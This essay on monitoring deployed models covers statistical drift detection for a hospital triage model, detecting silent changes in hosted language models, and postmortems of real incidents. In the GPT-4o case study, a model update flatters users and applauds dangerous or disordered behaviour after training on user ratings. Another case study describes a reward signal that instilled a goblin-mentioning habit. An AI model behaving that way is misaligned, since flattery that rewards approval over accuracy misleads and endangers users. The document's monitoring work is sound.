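The two ordinary weeks at the start shrank the stake to 0.11. After a stable year, almost nothing would be left, and the gambler would need most of another year to win it back. Practical versions therefore keep opening new bets, each with a smaller share of the original stake than the last. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, gives the bet that opens at step t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). If the triage analyst opened a bet every week with those shares, a rise to 15% after a stable year would take about nine weeks to catch, compared with five for CUSUM. In return, the chance of any false alarm over the model's whole life is at most 5%.

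Farran's own monitor tracks calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match what happens. In 10,000 simulated runs, it raised false alarms in 3.8% and needed an average of 77 observations to detect an abrupt change. It needed 1,919 when drift began in one region of the data and spread. An older method called ADWIN did better in this test, with false alarms in 0.9% of runs and average delays of 27 observations for abrupt changes and 115 for spreading drift, though it has no guarantee for endless monitoring. Several other standard detectors, on their default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of runs. A hospital would be better off with a simple CUSUM than with one of those detectors untuned.

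Farran's guarantee also assumes that, while nothing is wrong, the observations behave like independent draws from one fixed distribution. In real data, weekends, outbreaks and returning patients violate this assumption. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested detectors of this family on real forecasting data, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends publishing a raw count of alarms on clean data next to any claim of validity, and it seems hospitals should ask vendors for at least that count.

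### The argument for statistical guarantees

Dolin and colleagues argued in 2025 that tests with known error rates should be standard for medical AI. They say clinicians mostly check models by hand and at irregular intervals, and may notice a decline only after it has hurt patients. Their first test raises an alarm if the data show that baseline performance, M₀, exceeds current performance, M₁, by more than a tolerance τ. A second test raises an alarm if the data show that M₁ is below a fixed minimum, wherever the model started. A model that falls from 95% to 91% fails the first test with a tolerance of three points but passes the second with a minimum of 90%. A hospital probably wants both, because a good model can decline a long way before it fails the second test, and a model that was poor from the beginning can pass the first.

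As evidence of neglect, they cite the finding that 9% of FDA-registered tools have a surveillance plan. That figure comes from a review of the public summaries of 692 devices, and 62 of the summaries described a prospective study after release. A provider can monitor a device without saying so in its summary, so the true share may be higher.

This position paper does not test its proposals on a deployed model. It covers only predictive models and leaves the shortage of labels as an open problem. It rightly criticizes some rival methods for assuming that patients in the same hospital are statistically independent, but its own tests assume independence within each period, so the criticism applies to them too.

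### Late labels

If the label is whether a patient returns within 30 days, the newest complete data are a month old, so the CUSUM alarm that came in week six would come in week ten or eleven.

Using labels as they arrive is faster than waiting for all of them, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose half of the patients the model missed return within a week and the rest over the next three. An analyst who counts last week's errors today finds only half of them, so the model always seems to have just improved. The analyst can avoid this by comparing errors found within seven days of each recent case with errors found within seven days in the baseline. This comparison assumes that delays have not changed. If a nearby clinic closes and patients return to the hospital sooner, the early count rises even though the model is as accurate as before.

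Another option is to use a substitute label that arrives earlier. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. A substitute is useful only while it remains linked to the real outcome, and that link can also drift.

### Auditing a random sample

When labels never arrive, a clinician can supply them by reading the full records of a random sample of patients and deciding how urgent each case was. Auditing two records a month from each of the 200 hospitals covers 400 patients. If the model still misses 20 patients per thousand, as it did originally, the audit should find about eight misses a month. If the analyst investigates whenever the monthly count reaches 13, the false alarm rate is about 6%, and the audit catches a doubling of the miss rate roughly four times in five.

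A small audit like this can reveal a large failure, but it has almost no chance of revealing the rise from 20 to 22, which takes about 80,000 patients on each side to detect.

The sample has to be random, and the reviewers have to judge the cases correctly. Both assumptions fail easily. Staff who choose which records to review tend to pick the ones that already worried them. Reviewers who can see the model's ranking may be swayed by it, so it is better to hide the ranking. An audit can deliberately include more of the uncertain cases, where errors are more likely, as long as the analyst gives those cases less weight afterwards.

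### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Some methods do without new labels and use the probabilities that the model attaches to its own answers. Let S be the model's stated probability that an answer is right. If answers with S = 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and the same holds for every other value, then

share of answers that are right = average S

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves this separately for each answer a classifier can give. In the triage case, suppose the model labels 800 of 1,000 patients as able to wait and gives them an average 2.5% probability of needing urgent care. The estimated number of missed patients is 800 × 0.025 = 20, and calculating it requires no outcomes. Guan and colleagues describe a variant that uses old labelled data to set a confidence cut-off, so that the share of answers above it matches the known accuracy. The share of new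 answers above the same cut-off then estimates current accuracy.

The method can handle covariate shift. If 200 of those 800 patients now have vaguer symptoms and the model gives them a 4% chance of needing urgent care instead of 2.5%, the estimate rises to 600 × 0.025 + 200 × 0.04 = 23. This is correct as long as 4% of such patients actually need urgent care.

A confidence-based estimate fails under concept drift because the model's probabilities describe the old relation between inputs and outcomes. After the switch to codes, "abdominal pain" covers sicker patients than before, but the model hasn't learned this. If it assigns the same probabilities as before, the estimate stays at 20 while the hospital misses 22. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model can remain confident in answers that have become wrong. Confidence-based estimates are therefore least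 reliable under concept drift, where input monitoring is also weakest. An error estimate clearly outperformed an input monitor in the wireless-network experiment, but that result shouldn't reassure anyone worried about concept drift.

Calibration often worsens in practice. Guan and colleagues describe seven models of acute kidney injury that, over nine years, continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true frequencies. A CUSUM can track calibration directly if some labels are available. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), such a chart gave no signal while an image classifier was well calibrated, then signalled when images of birds and planes appeared, which were not in the training data. The chart's statistic also rose without limit when it was computed from the classifier's raw scores,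 so the analyst has to calibrate the model before starting the chart.

A chart can also track the model's outputs, adjusted for patient mix. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 simulation study, used details such as age and sex to predict how often an imaging AI should report each finding. It then used a CUSUM to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a finding was reported. The adjustment removes some false alarms caused by a change in patients, but the chart still can't show whether extra findings are mistakes. A real outbreak of pneumonia would look the same as a model that had started reporting pneumonia in patients who didn't have it.

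All of these methods need some labels, if only to check the calibration. It makes sense to run one of them daily and use the monthly audit to test whether its estimates still match what reviewers find.

### When a warning prevents the outcome

Labels can mislead even when they are complete and arrive on time. For example, a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate might flag 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and miss ten others who will deteriorate. Staff treat all 100 flagged patients.

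| | No treatment | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent precision | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Apparent share of cases caught | 80% | 67% | 50% |

The model is the same in every column, but each patient whom treatment saves goes into the records as a false alarm, so the model looks worse as treatment improves. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs.

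This bias can also look like drift. Suppose treatment prevents three-quarters of cases, but in the first month staff act on only a third of the warnings, and 30 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate. A year later, staff trust the model and act on every warning, and only 10 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate. Apparent precision has fallen from 30% to 10%, which would set off any accuracy monitor. Retraining on these records would make things worse, because the new model would learn that patients who resemble the treated ones are safe.

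The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If the triage model wrongly ranks a patient as able to wait, the patient may go home without a scan, and then nobody records the error.

One remedy is to withhold the model's output from a few patients at random and measure accuracy on them alone. This gives a fair estimate, but a hospital that flags 100 patients a month and withholds 5% of the warnings collects only 60 such patients a year, enough to know the precision to within about 12 percentage points either way. The ethical objection also grows once the model is part of normal care, because those patients then get less than the standard. A hospital seems unlikely to do this for a sepsis warning, though it might for a model that schedules follow-up calls.

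Another remedy is to monitor patients' outcomes directly, such as deaths among everyone admitted. People ultimately care about these outcomes, but they also depend on staffing, new drugs and the season, so the model's effect is difficult to isolate. Teams that do neither should at least record whether staff saw and acted on each warning. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the warnings are preventing harm or the model has become less accurate.

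### Decline in one group

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients speak the hospital's main language and 100 do not, and the model ranks 10% of each group wrongly. An update then lowers the error rate to 9% in the first group and raises it to 19% in the second. The total is still 81 + 19 = 100 errors, so monitoring overall accuracy will not detect the change, even though the smaller group's error rate has almost doubled.

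Charting each group separately is difficult for small groups because they have few labelled cases. The table shows how many labelled cases are needed from one group, both before and after a change, for an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% false alarm rate. The last column assumes 100 labels a week, five of them from the group.

| Rise in the group's error rate | Cases needed in each period | Time to collect them afterwards |
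|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 40 weeks |
| 10% to 15% | 690 | 2.6 years |
| 10% to 12% | 3,840 | 15 years |

A single hospital can therefore detect only very large falls in accuracy for a small group within a year. If the 200 hospitals pool their data, each contributing 100 labels a week, the group supplies 1,000 cases a week, and the analyst has enough for the last row in four weeks. Pooling would still hide a fault confined to one hospital, because each hospital is itself a small subgroup of the pooled data.

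Where pooling is impossible, the hospital can take more of its labels from the smaller group. If half of the 100 weekly labels came from that group, 690 cases would take 14 weeks. The figure for everyone else would be less precise, which is probably acceptable when there is reason to think the group is at risk, as there might be for patients over 80 after a change in how nurses record complaints.

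Monitoring accuracy by group usually requires someone to name the groups first. Dolin and colleagues suggest a test that needs no such list. It marks each prediction as right or wrong and checks whether the combination of patient features and correctness has changed, so it can respond to a local decline even when average accuracy is stable. They also propose searching for the group with the largest fall in accuracy, subject to a minimum size. Among hundreds of small groups, at least one will show a fall by chance, so an analyst should confirm the result on new patients before acting on it. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for thresholds fixed in advance and chosen for their clinical relevance. For small groups, a hospital may never have enough data of its own to detect a change as small as a two-percentage-point rise in the error rate, even if that change is clinically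 relevant.

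## Detecting changes in the behaviour of language models

The methods so far depend on telling a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose the triage hospitals also use a language model to draft discharge letters, and the model runs on its provider's servers. Many letters would be acceptable for the same patient, so an analyst has no single correct text to compare a draft with. The letters can also get worse overnight, even though the patients, the staff and the hospitals' instructions stay the same.

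A provider can change a hosted model by retraining its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), compressing them to save money, or rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message). It can also route some requests to a different model or to servers with different settings. Software faults can alter the output too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Many providers let customers request a fixed version of a model, but customers have no practical way to check that they are getting it.

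### Changed behaviour and lost capability

In 2023 many users suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on the same tasks. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of opinion-survey questions the model answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%.

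*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an AI as Normal Technology essay replying to the first version of the study, objected that behaviour is different from capability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Later fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, mostly affects which capabilities it displays in response to a given prompt. The essay also pointed out that the original prime test used only prime numbers. In a further test on 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime.

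The figures above come from a revised version of the study, which added 500 composite numbers and still found a large fall. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most such numbers have a small factor such as 2, 3 or 5. The essay excluded every number with a factor below 30. It seems the March version could identify composites with small factors but guessed at the others.

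The result on programming supports the essay more clearly. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share of correct programs was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version. The model had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

That is little help to a customer whose software expects bare code, as the essay accepts. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that people come to trust a certain behaviour, and applications built on it start to malfunction when the model changes. A customer's tests should therefore cover both format and content and score them separately, because a formatting failure may need only a line of code to fix, while a content failure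 may require another model.

### Test suites and sample size

A behavioural regression test runs a fixed set of prompts on an old and a new version of a model and compares the results. It needs criteria that a program or a reviewer can apply even when many answers are acceptable. Testers can run code written by the model on cases with known results, and they can use a checklist to check whether a letter names the right medicines. A second language model can grade tone or helpfulness, provided that the grader stays the same. Testers can compare length and refusals by counting words and refused prompts.

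Suppose the hospitals check whether each draft letter lists the patient's medicines correctly. The old version passes on 450 of 500 cases (90%), and the new version passes on 430 of another 500 (86%). The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the two percentages, is

√(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.86 × 0.14/500) = 0.0205

or about 2.05 percentage points. The fall of four points is 1.95 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 2,000 cases per version, the standard error halves to 1.03 points. The same fall is then 3.9 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large only about once in 10,000 comparisons. For an 80% chance of catching a true fall of this size, the hospitals would need about 1,030 cases per version. With 500 they would catch it only about half the time.

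Running both versions on the same cases takes fewer cases to detect a change, because only the cases whose result changes matter. Suppose that, of 500 cases, 30 go from pass to fail and 10 go from fail to pass, so the net loss is still 20. If the versions were equally good, each of the 40 changed cases would be equally likely to go either way, and the net result would typically vary by √40, or 6.3. A loss of 20 is 3.2 times that, and a net change at least that large would occur by chance in about 2 of every 1,000 comparisons. Using the same cases helps because a case that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. If the two sets of results were unrelated, about 106 of the 500 cases would change, and the loss of 20 would again fall just short of significance.

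Some answers change even when the model doesn't, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. An analyst can measure this by running the old version twice and comparing the answers. When Chen and colleagues did so with GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey, 2.8% of the answers differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed, so most of that change came from differences between the versions.

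Comparing answers one by one also reveals changes that don't show up in average accuracy. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version had corrected some mistakes and made new ones. A hospital would want to know which patients the new mistakes affect, even if overall accuracy had stayed the same.

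A fixed suite covers only what its designers included. Also, if a developer tunes a model against the same prompts for long enough, the score will improve more than the model does. Replacing some of the prompts for each run limits this second problem, and the prompts that are kept still allow a paired comparison between runs.

### What providers check

Providers run test suites before a release, and staff also test the model by hand. Some then release a new version in stages, first to a small "canary" group and then to everyone if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a common fault, but a fault that affects one request in a thousand may produce too few complaints at the first stage for anyone to notice.

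In an A/B test, the provider assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares how the two groups respond. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the model and not from a change in its users. The test can detect only what the provider measures, which is often ratings, stated preferences and how much people use the product.

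After release, providers also rely on complaints. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated weeks of public complaints that Codex, its programming agent, had got worse. As Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, engineers changed the feedback tool to trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had produced it. They found slightly worse results on some older machines, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

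The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Changes in how people used Codex may partly explain it. More sessions ran so long that the model had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, and accuracy fell with each summary. A change in inputs can therefore increase complaints about an unchanged model.

### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can run regression tests too, but frequent testing gets expensive. One attempt to test five models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Cheaper methods detect only whether the model has changed, leaving the quality of its answers to be checked later.

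One approach is to compare the distribution of a model's outputs in two periods. *You've Changed* (2025) applied the KS test to linguistic features of a model's text and could identify whether two samples came from the same model. The method could also detect subtle prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the input to alter the output. The prompts have to be the same in both periods, or a change in what people ask will look like a change in the model.

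Chauvin and colleagues instead track the probabilities behind the text. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some providers will return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. The tracker sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities. They vary a little between identical requests, partly because a server processes requests in batches with other people's. The tracker therefore repeats the request, averages the values for each token, and calculates

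S = average over tokens of |mean before − mean after|

If three tokens have means of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before and −0.56, −1.11 and −3.15 after, S is (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.15)/3 = 0.10. Shuffling the responses, as in the MMD test, shows how often chance produces a value that large.

The researchers compared this method with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The AUROC here measures how well a method separates changed models from unchanged ones. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

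| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The uncertainty ranges for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap widely, so the advantage in accuracy may not be real, but their costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

The team then tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests, for up to several months. It found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be stable. It found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so there is no way to calculate how many of the alarms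 were false. At least one was probably trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

OpenRouter connects customers to many providers, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach there return log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocks one-token requests there.

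*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, B3IT, that needs only the model's text output. The method looks for prompts on which the two likeliest tokens are almost exactly tied in probability. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the model should always choose the likeliest token. On a tied prompt, tiny numerical differences between runs still make the answer vary. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

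The monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If both tokens are equally likely, the three answers to one prompt will match with a probability of 1/4, so they would match for every one of the five prompts by chance about once in 1,000 checks. In tests on open models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.88 for $67.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed only one of them, in which the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many parameters.

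Both methods can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no noticeable effect on users, so an alarm is a reason to run a fuller test, as with input monitoring. At these prices, a hospital could run one of these trackers every hour and test the model on its 500 letters only when the tracker raises an alarm. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because a provider could, for example, shorten its answers at busy times without changing the first token.

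### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Over the weekend, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT applauding dangerous decisions, according to BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user posed as someone with an eating disorder and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

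According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish the share of users affected or how often the model gave sycophantic answers. But the update had been fully released, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

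The update's scores on the fixed test suites generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test, and a larger test would only make the company more confident in the misleading result. OpenAI noted that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, so the problem may have come from the combination.

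Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as grounds to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain about answers from Anthropic's model Claude. The complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, so Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model.

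| Fault | Began | Models | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| A misconfiguration inserted stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3, perhaps Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

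Anthropic published the shares of requests and users affected only for the routing fault. The fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

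Even a low rate of misrouted requests can affect many users. At a constant rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The harm was also uneven, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next ones sent there too. Some people therefore had a much worse model for a whole session while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

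Rare faults are also hard to detect with a test suite. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server passes a test 50% of the time instead of 90%. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall pass rate falls by 0.32 percentage points, and an analyst would need about 140,000 independent prompts per period for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 16% go there, the rate falls by 6.4 points and about 440 prompts are enough. An outside monitor such as B3IT would have had the same difficulty in mid-August. Its 15 requests a day would have reached a wrong server about once every eight days, and one odd answer does not trigger its alarm.

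Anthropic gave further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could pass a test despite making one. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations users complained about. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change, because it was a standard one. A log that showed complaints alongside every change to the system, including routine ones, might have saved days.

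On 17 September, the company marked the incident as resolved on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025). It said it had developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and that it would run quality tests continuously on the servers its customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

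### Two postmortems from 2026

In spring 2026, users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code. The model's weights were the same, and the faults were in the software around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
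- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until the fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. If that meant a fall from 90% to 87%, a test would need roughly 1,800 independent prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic did not report what share of users or requests was affected.

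Many employees were also using builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and an unrelated display change hid the deletion bug in most sessions. An outsider tracking the model through Anthropic's API would have found nothing, because none of the three changes affected the API. Records of actual use were more informative. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public build, test every system prompt change on each model separately, and release risky changes gradually.

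Users noticed the GPT-4o problem and both sets of Claude faults before the companies' tests detected them. But faults that tests catch before release rarely lead to a public postmortem, so these cases don't show that complaints generally work better than tests. Users also don't reliably notice changes they enjoy.

Some changes are also too gradual to stand out in any one release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI found the increase during a check prompted by user complaints about an overfamiliar tone, after a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word. The increase did not seem alarming at the time.

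The habit of mentioning goblins became much more common after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI broke the mentions down by the personality users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the other responses. The cause was a training signal for that personality that tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started to train GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often, so the company added an instruction against mentioning them in Codex.

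## Measuring rare harms across millions of users

A provider can't count most harms by searching for a word, as OpenAI could with goblins. A user who is thinking about suicide may never write the word, and a novelist or a nurse may write it every day. To estimate how often a harm occurs in real use, a provider has to define it, sample conversations, classify them, check some of the results by hand and correct the total for the classifier's mistakes.

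### Defining the event and drawing the sample

The definition has to specify whether to count users or conversations. Suppose a million people each have 20 conversations a week, and one person in a thousand has a single conversation that shows suicidal intent. The weekly rate is 0.1% of users but 0.005% of conversations. The choice also affects the false positive rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of users at least once a week.

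The sample of conversations should be random and large. If the true rate of a harm is 0.1%, a reviewer would expect to find ten cases in 10,000 conversations, but could easily find five or sixteen by chance. Estimating the rate to within 10% of its true value takes about 400 cases, and so about 400,000 conversations. That is too many for people to read, so providers use a classifier, often a language model with written instructions.

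### What a classifier does to a low rate

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Here is what happens in a million conversations with a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Real cases | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
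| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8% of the flagged conversations are real cases. A provider that published the share of conversations flagged as the rate of real cases would report 1.09%, eleven times the true rate.

Raising the sensitivity to 95% would change the total only slightly, to 10,940, while halving the false positive rate would cut it to 5,895. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains that false positives dominate for rare events because they contribute a relative error equal to the false positive rate divided by the true rate, which is ten here.

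The raw total is also a poor measure of change. If the harm doubled to 2,000 cases, the classifier would flag 11,780 conversations, an increase of 8%. If the harm stayed the same but the false positive rate rose to 1.1%, the total would increase by 9%. A small change in how people phrase harmless messages could therefore be mistaken for a doubling of the harm.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

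Let θ be the true rate, r the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The share of conversations that the classifier flags is

p = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate. But that works only because the analyst knows f exactly:

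| False positive rate the analyst assumes | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate, f, doubles the corrected rate or makes it negative. Checking 1,000 harmless conversations by hand would leave f uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way. To get the corrected rate to within 20% of its true value, reviewers would have to check about 1.2 million harmless conversations, which is more than the original sample contained.

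Checking the flagged conversations takes far less work. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 10,890, they should find about 83 real cases, which implies about 900 among all the flagged conversations. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated total of 1,000, give or take about 200.

The sensitivity is harder to measure. The 100 missed cases are scattered among 989,110 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read almost 10,000 of those to find one. Using a set of known cases would be quicker, but it would overestimate the sensitivity and make the corrected rate too low, because known cases tend to be obvious. A better method is to include extra borderline cases and reweight them, as in the hospitals' audit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* recommends drawing the hand-checked cases from the same weighted random sample as the estimate itself,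 because classifiers may make more mistakes on risky or widely seen material.

A model's errors can lead to overestimates or underestimates. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 British police logs, a language model overestimated all four kinds of vulnerability it looked for. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault it should have. As a rough illustration from the paper, if a checker that weak reported faults in 10% of cases, the true share might be 29% to 56%. When a checker flags nothing, as happened in one set of cases, no formula can recover the true rate.

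Another approach, prediction-powered inference, corrects the classifier's overall result using its average error on a random sample labelled by people. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) used 1,000 labelled posts to correct the results for 17.7 million. This is reasonable for something common, but for a harm with a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 random conversations would contain about one real case, and the margin of error would be six times the rate. The method also assumes that the classifier's errors stay the same throughout the period, so a provider would need to label a new sample whenever its users or model change.

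### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

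Some users appear in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Platformer, a technology newsletter, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. At 800 million, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

To produce the figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions, reviewed them with outside clinicians and used an automated system to flag conversations. It says that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. The announcement does not give the number of conversations sampled or the classifier's error rates, or say whether the percentages are raw or corrected. These omissions matter at such low rates. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier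 with 90% sensitivity must wrongly flag fewer than one in 11,000 of the other messages for even half of its flags to be right. The figures may also undercount cases. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier behind its content blocking sometimes underestimates how severe a message is.

The figures do not show whether ChatGPT causes distress. A person may be suicidal before opening the chat and may feel better, worse or the same afterwards, and the 0.15% would be the same in each case. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a comparison, such as following similar people who do and do not use the chatbot, or introducing a safeguard for randomly chosen users first.

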